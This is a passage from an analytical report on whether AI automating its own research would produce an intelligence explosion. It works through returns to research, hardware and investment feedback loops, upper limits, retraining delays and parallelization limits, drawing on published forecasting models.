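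Even an accurate k might not stay constant. If the estimate fits writing and testing code but not planning a year of research, AI would take over most tasks on schedule, then slow down at the ones that matter most for further acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of research "taste" as one possible reason people might remain necessary, and they expect such bottlenecks could weaken the feedback over time.

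METR's tasks are also tidier than real research. They have a clear scope, need little background knowledge, and can be scored by a computer. METR rates tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, and the average task has only 3.2 of them. AI may be able to do a tidy eight-hour task long before it can do eight hours of work in which nobody knows what a good result would look like. If AI improves equally fast at both, this gap changes only the date at which it reaches a given share, because the conditions depend on growth rates. METR found the same doubling time for 50% and 80% reliability, which is mildly reassuring, but that comparison does not cover messy work.

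Tadepalli draws the inputs independently, although faster algorithmic progress should raise both efficiency and the part of horizon growth that comes from software. Correcting this would probably make little difference, because if 56% of simulations meet the first condition and 85% meet the second, between 41% and 56% must meet both, however closely the two are linked. It may matter more that the data cover different periods. The staff figures mostly cover the years since late 2022, but the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. Efficiency returns are so close to 1 that a small error in either growth rate could reverse the result.

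The value of σ is also uncertain because nobody has measured how easily one AI research task can replace another. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from *GATE*, which treats the relation between human and AI labour as constant but acknowledges that the real relation is probably more complex and changes over time. This uncertainty has little effect on the simulations because the capability condition usually holds by a wide margin.

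The model's most important omission is compute for anything except running AI researchers. A company also needs chips to train new models and test ideas, which leaves fewer for AI labour. Tadepalli's conditions are necessary for acceleration within the model, but they would not be sufficient in a company short of compute for experiments.

The model also leaves out superhuman judgement, which could make it too pessimistic. It would count AI that chose research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, as if many ordinary researchers could match one brilliant one. It therefore cannot represent an explosion that depends on such judgement.

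### Where progress stays smooth

In the simulations, progress usually fails to keep accelerating because efficiency improves too slowly. If efficiency grows more slowly each year than staff, r_E is below 1, and counting experimental compute as part of research effort lowers it to 0.8. When r_E is below 1, progress eventually slows even if AI can do nearly every task.

Capability fails only under less favourable settings, as Tadepalli's formula shows when one or two inputs change and the rest stay at their baselines:

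| Setting | Capability returns |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.45 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days, the average for 2019–2025 | 2.3 |
| σ = 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti | 1.9 |
| k = 0.52 | 1.4 |
| σ = 0, so that the scarcest task sets the pace | 1.3 |
| k = 0.34 | 0.9 |
| k = 0.52 and σ = 0.3 | 0.8 |

A very low tail index breaks the condition on its own. Otherwise, at least two values must be unfavourable. The most plausible combination is that long tasks make up much of real research and are hard to do without. People would then become the bottleneck, and cheaper AI labour would hardly help.

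Both conditions describe long-run growth, and progress could speed up a lot before then. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI workers per person, and AI goes from doing 50% of research tasks to 99%, which would take a little over three years at Tadepalli's estimated pace. Research effort would rise about 165-fold. Even if λ were only 0.5, so that the pace of progress rose with the square root of research effort, progress would become about 13 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. Progress could therefore surge for a time even if r_E were below 1 and the acceleration later faded.

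The same is true if some tasks always need people. If AI could never do 3% of research, self-sustaining acceleration would be impossible. But the ceiling set by human labor would still be about 8,000 times today's research effort at σ = 0.61 and 150 times at σ = 0.3, so years of progress could still happen in months.

At Tadepalli's baseline of 1.07, by contrast, each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate by only about 5% once AI did nearly all tasks, so growth would look almost steady. Progress stays smooth throughout only if the return is near or below 1 and either AI takes over research tasks slowly or the company has too little compute to give its researchers much AI labour.

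## What feedback through hardware and investment adds

The software-only condition assumes that AI researchers have a fixed stock of chips. Ord also assumes this when deriving the condition, arguing that compute would grow much more slowly than software efficiency during an explosion. The assumption is reasonable for an explosion that lasts months. But if software improvements alone are too weak to cause one, progress takes years, and in that time AI may help to design better chips, build more of them and earn the money to pay for them.

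### How long each loop takes

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways in which AI could speed up its own development:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and methods for running models | About three months to train a new leading model, much less to improve an existing one |
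| Chip technology | Does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Weeks to start making a new design, but about a year to make as many chips as already exist |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with the help of robots | Years to build a factory |

The one-year figure is a rough estimate based on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about every 12 months. A developer could get enough new chips for one large training run sooner by giving that run a bigger share of them.

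They expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can collect data on their own work and test the results on a computer. Chip research is more varied, relies on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, and needs physical experiments. Chip production comes last because it also requires advanced robots, an area where AI has improved relatively slowly.

This order leads to three kinds of intelligence explosion. Software might be enough by itself. If not, software and chip technology together might cause an "AI-technology" explosion, and if that fails too, adding chip production might cause a "full-stack" explosion. An explosion that needs the slower loops would be less sudden, because software must have been too weak to cause one earlier. The extra loops don't slow software down.

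Investment is another way for AI to speed up its own development. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, note that abundant AI could greatly increase the production of ordinary goods and speed up research outside AI. The extra income can pay for more chips and more research. Investors can provide money before the income arrives, so this feedback loop may start early. But if chip factories are running at full capacity, extra money mostly raises chip prices until new factories open.

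### What hardware research has achieved

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is the best-known evidence on chip research, and at first it seems to count against acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as evidence that steady progress requires ever more research effort.

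The same figures, however, imply high returns to research. An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors per chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives returns to research, r, of about 5, close to the value in the Full Takeoff Model. Progress became much harder, but each doubling of effort still came with about five doublings of transistors per chip. When the number of human researchers grows slowly, such returns lead to fading growth. They could lead to acceleration if AI systems do the research, because the number of AI researchers rises with every improvement in chips.

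An r of 5 is probably too high for AI research on chips. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the figure covers laboratories and equipment as well as cognitive effort. AI could multiply cognitive effort without adding equipment. If cognitive effort accounted for half of research effort, the returns to it alone would be about 2.5. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also expect returns to fall as chips approach physical limits, but still think that doubling cognitive effort would more than double chip performance per dollar.

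They estimate that better chip technology could raise effective compute by about six orders of magnitude before reaching those limits. Making more chips could add another five, and capturing all the sun's energy from space could add nine more. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an advance about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continues, better chip technology could produce about two more such advances, and making more chips could produce about two, or about five with all the sun's energy.

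Six orders of magnitude is about 20 doublings, so the physical limits would allow a large acceleration in hardware but would limit how long it could last. If chip performance per dollar doubled every three months, it would reach the limit in five years.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give these probabilities that progress would accelerate after full automation, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war:

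| Loops | Probability of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| All three | about 90% |

These are judgements informed by past returns, and the loops share some uncertainties. If software and chip technology were independent, the chance that at least one would be strong enough would be 82.5%, before counting cases in which they succeed only together. The lower figure of 75% makes sense if whatever weakens one loop is likely to weaken the other.

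### How weak loops can accelerate together

Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and r is 0.6 in each field. Progress in either field would slow down if the other stopped improving. But AI labour depends on both, because better software gets more work out of each FLOP and better chips provide more FLOP for the same money. If software efficiency and FLOP per dollar both double, a fixed budget buys four times as much AI labour.

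With λ = 1 and the same starting speed in both fields, the doublings take these times:

| Doubling | One field improves, the other stands still | Both fields improve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 19 months | 9.5 months |
| Third | 30 months | 7.6 months |
| Fourth | 48 months | 6 months |
| Fifth | 76 months | 4.8 months |

Twice as much AI labour would not offset the growing difficulty of research, but four times as much would more than offset it.

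Davidson, Halperin and colleagues generalise this to a network of research fields in which progress or automation in one field makes research in others more productive. They also include the economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

With only software, chips and spending on compute, Jones's equation gives a simple version of such a condition. AI labour is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so their doublings add up. Progress accelerates if:

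$$a_S r_S + a_H r_H + \phi > 1$$

Here a_S and a_H are the shares of software and hardware research that AI does, weighted by cost, and r_S and r_H are the returns in each field. φ is the number of times spending on compute doubles when AI labour doubles. The formula assumes a constant number of human researchers and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks.

In a standard growth model with the same elasticity, φ is roughly the share of the economy's work that AI does. This assumes that companies spend a constant share of output on compute and that investment in other equipment has had time to adjust. If AI does 10% of the work, φ is about 0.1. If AI and robots do all of it, φ is 1, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots. Any improvement in the robots' technology then makes growth accelerate, as long as raw materials don't become too scarce.

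Hardware and investment feedback loops that look unimportant can make up for a shortfall in software. If r_S is 0.7, software alone falls well short of the threshold, even if AI does all the software research. If AI also does 5% of hardware research and r_H is 5, the total rises to 0.95. Another 0.1 from investment brings it to 1.05, just above the threshold.

### How much automation is enough?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI. In it, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to growth to infinity within six years. They call the simulation simple, and real growth would hit a limit before reaching infinity. But the result shows that an explosion could happen before AI has taken over most research outside software.

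The 5% figure is easy to misread, because passing the threshold is different from accelerating quickly. In the simple formula, if AI does all the software research, r_S is 0.9 and r_H is 5, progress depends on the share of hardware research that AI does. This table leaves out investment and again sets λ to 1:

| Share of hardware research done by AI | Total returns | Length of each doubling of AI labour compared with the last | Increase in AI labour before it grows ten times as fast |
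|---|---|---|---|
| None, with chips fixed | 0.9 | 108% | never |
| 5% | 1.15 | 98% | 10^39-fold |
| 20% | 1.9 | 90% | 4 million-fold |
| 50% | 3.4 | 75% | 290-fold |
| 100% | 5.9 | 56% | 16-fold |

At 5% automation of hardware research, progress accelerates so slowly that it would reach its limit before becoming ten times as fast. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that software and chip technology together can improve by only about 19 orders of magnitude. The six-year result is therefore probably due much more to software research and the simulation's initial rate of progress than to the 5% automation elsewhere.

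At 50% or more, hardware research would cause a strong acceleration even though software alone falls short. But the last two rows ignore the time needed to make chips, so they show how strong the feedback is, not how quickly it would work.

They also assume that abundant AI labour can partly make up for scarce human labour. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, progress would fade unless AI kept taking over more tasks. Chan and colleagues accept that fast enough automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks, but note that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow research.

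A long feedback loop can also fail at any link. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it, then add up the strengths of all the loops. If a loop has three links, and a 1% improvement at each produces only a 0.5% improvement at the next, its strength is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The loop from better AI to higher revenue, new factories, more chips and back to better AI has several such links, so it is likely to be weak until AI does much of the work at each of them.

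### Letting the model choose investment

The formula takes as given the share of output that companies spend on compute. *GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model of AI and the economy, instead calculates how much investment would be worthwhile. A single planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software, aiming to make people as well off as possible over time. Adjustment costs make rapid expansion more expensive than the same expansion spread over several years.

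As in the Full Takeoff Model, AI can do a larger share of tasks as the effective compute of training runs passes successive thresholds. Companies also need compute to run AI on those tasks, so they must split chips between training and everyday use. The tasks that AI cannot yet do still limit output.

In a model where a planner chooses investment, raising the training requirement delays rapid growth in two ways. More compute is needed, and the planner has less reason to give up consumption to buy chips now because the reward is further away. The Full Takeoff Model has only the first effect after its wake-up point, because investment then grows at preset rates.

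The elasticity of substitution has most effect while AI can do only some of the tasks. Suppose AI labour is unlimited and people move freely to the remaining work. Leaving aside limits on ordinary capital, output can rise at most by these factors:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Elasticity of 0.3 | Elasticity of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 27 | 366 |

At the lower elasticity, AI contributes much less income to reinvest until it can do nearly everything, so growth stays slower for longer and more of the eventual increase comes near the end.

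Modeling a planner who knows how AI will develop helps work out what would be worth building, but it is a poor guide to what companies will build. Real investors don't know the training requirement, and much of the benefit of their research may go to competitors. Both problems would probably make them invest less, and later, than the planner would. But companies racing to be first might spend more than is worthwhile for society.

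### Power, factories and money

Chan and colleagues report that by 2026 leading AI companies were spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This spending shows that investors are willing to fund rapid growth, but it leaves less room for spending to keep multiplying. If AI investment started at 2% of an economy and grew 2.5-fold a year while the economy stayed the same size, it would reach 31% after three years.

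Cunningham and colleagues list electrical power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on future compute. Any one of these could limit compute even if the others do not. A company with enough money still has to wait for power stations and grid connections, and one with enough power may be unable to buy chips. AI could help people plan and build faster, but a factory that takes three years to build cannot start paying for itself, or supply chips for the next generation of AI, until it is finished.

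These limits matter because AI progress already relies on fast growth in spending. If budgets that had been growing 2.5-fold a year levelled off, AI would have to make both chips and software improve about 60% faster than they do now to keep progress at its present pace. AI could therefore speed up chip and software improvement considerably without any visible acceleration in overall AI progress.

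Economic growth could replace some of the lost growth in spending only if it became extraordinarily fast. Even if AI spending kept pace with output, an economy growing 30% a year would make up less than a third of the lost growth, measured logarithmically. The investment loop is therefore much weaker in the near term than its long-run condition suggests. It becomes powerful once AI and robots do most of the production work, which is also when they could shorten the delays in building power stations and factories.

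Rules could slow construction too. Cunningham and colleagues expect that politics and regulation could substantially delay deployment even if the technical conditions for acceleration hold. Governments could restrain the hardware loops more easily than software research, which is hard for outsiders to see. Chip factories and power stations are large, need permits and depend on suppliers in several countries.

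### Which smooth results depend on fixed hardware

Software returns slightly below 1 give smooth progress only while chips improve slowly. Estimates in this range include 0.83 for computer chess and Ho and Whitfill's 0.96 for language models when compute counts as a research input. With either value, fully automating software and hardware research would accelerate progress even if hardware returns were only 1, far below the historical figure. Progress would stay close to steady if AI took over only a small share of hardware research, or if its contribution only offset the slowdown in spending.

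More chips may also overcome a shortage of compute for experiments. But if experiments must grow with the largest training run to stay useful, new chips help only when the company doesn't also use them to enlarge that run. So if extra labour can't make up for missing experiments, progress can stay smooth even while compute is growing.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also expect more and better chips to allow further algorithmic gains after earlier ones have run out, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' findings on scale. If so, returns measured with a fixed stock of chips would underestimate the returns when the stock is growing.

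Tasks that need people are a more lasting reason for progress to stay smooth. Extra chips can remove this limit only if larger training runs let AI do more of those tasks. That is plausible, since Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software, but larger training runs would not help with tasks that people keep for legal reasons or because nobody trusts AI to do them.

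Cunningham and colleagues' definition of a self-sustaining acceleration holds training compute fixed, so an acceleration that depends on new chips would not count. It could still bring very rapid progress, though probably after a delay. Software progress might speed up when AI took over the research, then slow down for several years until there were enough AI-designed chips and new factories to speed it up again. A few years of steady progress after AI automated software research would therefore be good evidence against a software explosion, but only weak evidence against a later explosion that depends on new chips.

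## How upper limits and delays shape the acceleration

Software cannot improve forever, and every research step takes time, so every accelerating path eventually becomes an S-curve. The curve's steepness and height depend on where the limits lie and how long each step takes.

The equation for research output produces such a bend if returns fall as software improves. As an illustration with invented numbers, take β = 1, let the first doubling of efficiency take 12 months, and lower λ from 1.4 by 0.1 with each doubling. Since β is 1, r is equal to λ:

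| Doubling | λ just before it | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| First | – | 12 months |
| Second | 1.4 | 9.1 months |
| Third | 1.3 | 7.4 months |
| Fourth | 1.2 | 6.4 months |
| Fifth | 1.1 | 6.0 months |
| Sixth | 1.0 | 6.0 months |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 6.4 months |
| Eighth | 0.8 | 7.4 months |

Progress peaks at twice its original pace, and the tenth doubling takes 12 months again. If λ had stayed at 1.4, efficiency would have reached infinity after about four years.

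The peak pace of progress depends on how far λ starts above 1 and how quickly it falls. If λ fell by 0.05 per doubling, progress would peak at 3.5 times its original pace. If it started at 1.8 and fell by 0.1, the peak would be 12 times the original pace. So a forecaster who knows today's r still needs to know how quickly it will decline, and past data provide very little evidence about that.

### How much room software has left

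In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to estimate the distance to the limit. They start from the first AI that can fully automate AI research and assume that a developer trains it with 10^28 FLOP. A person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning, so this AI would learn about four orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person, though they allow for anything from two to six.

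They then guess how much more efficient than a person a learner could be:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain of the same size | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Better data | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| A better learning algorithm | 3- to 30-fold |
| Learning only what is relevant to AI research | 3- to 10-fold |
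| Combining the best of human variation | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3- to 10-fold |

These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so software alone could supply as much progress as 6 to 16 years at that rate.

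The largest item in the table is also one of the most doubtful. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but processes only about 10^9 data points in thirty years, if it takes in one per second. That is far too little data by the rules for training language models, but nobody knows whether those rules apply to brains. The gains would also be far larger than any yet observed. The largest measured gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is about 100-fold, over three years. They say that this part of their work involves a fair amount of guesswork.

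### Ten years of progress in one

To find out how dramatic an explosion might be, Davidson and Houlden ran simulations that begin when AI takes over all AI research. The stock of chips stays fixed, and r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit. Here r is the return to AI labour alone, because compute for experiments doesn't grow. Each simulation draws four inputs at random:

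| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response of progress to more parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input serves as λ, and again applies only to labour. When it is 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress about 23% faster.

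| Progress, at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden would trust only the first digit of these percentages. "Three years" means three years of the usual progress from better software and more compute combined. They attribute half of recent progress to each, so software alone has to make six years of its usual progress. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT.

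In the equations, much of this comes from the initial speed-up. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that pace, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. That passes the three-year mark with no further acceleration. At the median settings, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit. Progress gets only about a third faster in that time, then slows.

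The following figures come from putting different values into their equations and leaving the other inputs at their medians. They show how many years of overall progress software would bring in the first year:

| Initial speed-up | r starts at 0.6 | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 8-fold | 1.5 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 32-fold | 2.4 | 6.7 | 10.5 |

When r starts at 2.4, increasing the speed-up beyond 8-fold adds little, because software is already close to its limit by the end of the year. Achieving ten years of progress in one requires both high returns and a distant limit. The limit is more than ten years away in only 60% of the draws, which helps to explain why so few simulations achieve this. Davidson and Houlden think that 30 years of progress in one would require either 30 orders of magnitude of further improvement or an entirely new approach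 to AI.

Davidson and Houlden's simulations hold the number of chips fixed, which makes the results too low, because more chips would add to progress. But the simulations also assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and compute for experiments, so extra AI labour never hits a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, extra labour could at most double research effort, which would put the initial speed-up at or below the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

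### A burst without high returns

Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing every researcher with 30 AI systems of the same ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect faster thinking to help more than extra copies do. If progress responds to extra copies with an exponent of 0.3 and to faster thinking with an exponent of 0.5, the copies speed up progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, for a combined initial speed-up of about 15 times.

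Surveys of AI researchers gave estimates between 10-fold and 28-fold, depending on the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of eight-fold because weaker AI will already have made some of the easiest improvements. Their choice seems sensible, but all these estimates rest on imagining a company with such a workforce, since nobody has observed one yet.

If r is below 1, the burst that follows such a speed-up soon fades. With a 32-fold speed-up and r starting at 0.6, the first three months produce roughly a year and a half of overall progress, and the next nine months produce less than a year. To people outside the company, the first months could easily look like the start of a sustained explosion.

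The burst depends on the speed-up arriving suddenly, however. In the same equations, with r at 0.6 and the upper limit left aside, a sudden eightfold speed-up leaves software progress about 1.5 times as fast as today a year later. If the boost builds up evenly over five years instead, progress never gets more than about 25% faster than today. By the time the full boost arrives, earlier AI has made the easier improvements, and the remaining ones are much harder. (This leaves out growth in staff and chips before full automation, which would make progress faster throughout.)

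With r at 1.2 and no upper limit on efficiency, a gradual boost only postpones the burst. Efficiency reaches infinity after 31 months, compared with 11 months after a sudden boost. Gradual automation is therefore a strong reason to expect smooth progress if r is below 1, but a weak one if r is above 1.

Davidson and Houlden ran their own version with a five-year build-up, and the share of simulations with ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%. But they also raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the limit three orders of magnitude further away, because the simulation starts earlier, when software is less advanced. They suspect that these changes explain the difference, so the rise isn't evidence that gradual automation makes the burst bigger.

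### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

To show how growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, which Jones's equation does not allow, Ord uses a general rule in which technology improves at a rate f(A) that depends on its current level. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

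If the integral is finite, technology reaches infinity at a particular date. If it is infinite, that date never comes. (A must also keep growing along the way.)

In Jones's equation with full automation, f(A) is a constant times A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. Ord calls this power r, but in the notation used here it equals 1 + β(r − 1), so it is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. For example, λ = 1.2 and β = 1 give a power of 1.2, and the integral is finite. If the power is exactly 1, the integral is infinite and growth is exponential.

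Ord gives f(A) = A log A as an example between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so technology never reaches infinity. Growth is still faster than any exponential. In equal periods, A goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, for instance because they learned from each other's work. Ord admits that duplicated work or increasingly difficult research could easily break this pattern. The argument about continuous growth covers a narrow set of cases.

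His argument about generation time applies much more broadly. AI systems improve in steps, because somebody has to design and train a new system before it can help with the next one. If every cycle takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many cycles fit into a year. Each cycle adds a finite improvement, so technology cannot become infinite by any date, however quickly the improvements grow.

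Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough that they add up to a finite total. Halving the time with each generation is enough, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on have no finite total. The improvements can get smaller with each generation, as long as their total has no upper limit. Ord therefore thinks that growth to infinity depends almost entirely on how quickly generation times fall.

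A fixed generation time does much less to prevent an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example with λ = 1.2 and β = 1, continuous improvement leads to infinite efficiency after a little under eight years. With a new generation every three months, efficiency rises only about 9,000-fold in that time, but by the end each generation improves efficiency by almost 90%, compared with 16% at the start. Progress still accelerates throughout, and the delay does not change the threshold for r.

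Ord considers it quite plausible, though, that each generation would improve on the last by a constant factor. Generation time then limits how fast growth can get. Suppose every generation doubles efficiency, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time until it reaches a minimum of one month. Growth accelerates for about four years, then stays exponential at six times its initial rate. Without the minimum, efficiency would reach infinity after five years.

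Signs of acceleration can therefore be misleading. If a measure of AI capability kept growing in the pattern of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date. Ord also points out that whether the integral is finite depends on f(A) at every future level of technology. Measuring r above 1 today is some evidence that acceleration will continue, but it cannot establish how the process ends.

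### Training runs and retraining

In Ord's examples, a loop's generation time ranges from seconds for AI that rewrites the software around a model, to months for better pretraining, to decades for a new way of printing chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops continue.

Chan and colleagues regard training runs, which can take three months or more, as the most important slow step in software research. They mention two ways around this delay: improving an existing model after its main training, and using better algorithms to shorten the next run. They know of no direct evidence on how far either can go.

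Davidson and Houlden simulate the second option. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, the developer has to halve the length of training runs, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of efficiency, it now takes six. Retraining barely affects the results. With it, 57% of simulations compress three years of progress into one and 19% compress ten years into one, compared with 56% and 17% without it. Differences this small could easily come from the random draws.

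There is almost no effect in large part because the calculation allows training to become shorter without limit at the same cost. That is reasonable for modest accelerations. If progress is ten times as fast, a 90-day run has to shrink to nine days, which a developer could manage by training a less ambitious model. If progress is 100 times as fast, the run has to take less than a day, which may not be enough time for all the steps that must happen in sequence.

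*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a rough research note that Forethought published in 2025, finds longer delays:

| First training run | Effect of retraining | Length of the explosion, barring very extreme settings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | about three times as long | more than 10 months |
| 30 days | about twice as long | more than 7 months |

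The research note's delays are longer because its calculation starts with long training runs, while the simpler analysis assumes that developers have already shortened them considerably as progress sped up. If full automation arrives while leading companies still spend three months on a run, the note is the better guide to the first year. But the note concludes that progress would still accelerate, only more slowly.

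Retraining alone is unlikely to turn an intelligence explosion into smooth progress, but it could rule out an explosion that lasts days or weeks. If an explosion would otherwise take four months, a threefold delay would give people much more time to react.

### How many researchers can work at once

Progress can also be delayed when research is hard to divide into parts that can be done in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

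The same problem arises in AI research in two forms. First, some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one finish sooner. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

Since a constant λ doesn't capture this, Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. The limit rises as technology improves, for example when Anthropic develops better ways for teams of AI agents to coordinate. Research effort depends on whichever is smaller, the number of researchers or the limit. Trammell describes three possible outcomes:

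- The limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the usual condition for acceleration still applies.
- The limit rises more slowly, but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- The limit rises only fast enough for steady exponential growth. Automation may make progress faster, but it does not keep accelerating.

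A simple version of the idea in Jones's equation shows what this does to the threshold. Suppose a 1% rise in software efficiency raises the limit by π%, with π below 1. Once the limit matters, useful research effort grows in proportion to A^π, and progress accelerates only if r × π is above 1:

| r | π needed for progress to accelerate |
|---|---|
| 1.07 | more than 0.93 |
| 1.39 | more than 0.72 |
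| 1.89 | more than 0.53 |

With low returns, even a slight lag in coordination is enough to stop the acceleration. With higher returns, there is considerable room for delay.

Nobody has measured π. AI systems doing research may start with a big advantage, because copies of the same system can share code, notes and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a lot at first, but a single jump only postpones the problem. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a LessWrong post about his work, suggests that AI systems could largely solve the coordination problem by exchanging their internal states directly. The time experiments take would then be the main obstacle.

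Adding more copies of one system may also help less than expected, because they share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. He also notes that AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, so a limit on their number would not rule out acceleration.

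Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit rises. His underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying past improvements to see which ones researchers could have found at the same time and which depended on earlier ones. Both tests look feasible with current systems, although results from a small model may not apply to the largest ones.

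### Delays that AI cannot shorten

Training data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers already reduce their reliance on this data by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic scores. In fields such as biology, the feedback may have to come from slow, expensive real-world work.

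Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that better software includes learning the same things from less data, so progress does not require ever more data. Data quality is a harder problem, because once AI surpasses the best people, it can no longer learn from their work and has to produce better examples than any existing ones. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it. The argument is convincing for research tasks with clear scores, such as making training more efficient. It is weaker for judging which research direction will succeed in several years, because more AI labour cannot make the answer arrive sooner.

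People can add delays too. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. If a company spent two months on such checks before using each new generation, it could have at most six generations a year. Growth could still accelerate if each generation brought a larger percentage improvement than the last, but if the percentage stayed the same, growth would settle at a steady exponential rate.

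Whether a delay stops acceleration therefore depends on how the delay changes as AI improves. Retraining lengthens each generation, but each new generation still provides a larger or better workforce. Trammell's limit can be more serious because it may prevent the extra researchers from contributing at all. If π is too low, progress stops accelerating even when training is almost instant and software is many orders of magnitude from its limit.

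## What recent forecasts and measurements imply

Most estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all AI research. By late 2026, AI does enough of this research that forecasters can look for acceleration in current data. Many of them use the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025. It combines several mechanisms described so far, including scarce compute for experiments, research that gets harder over time and a growing stock of chips.

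### From time horizons to a compute requirement

The model has three stages:

| Stage | Milestone at the end | What sets the length of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff | Growth in coding time horizons, compute and staff |
| Automating research taste | Superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete | How much automated coding speeds up research, and how good AI's taste is and how fast it improves |
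| Self-improvement | Superintelligence, which beats the best people by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional | Whether taste improves fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find |

Research taste means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

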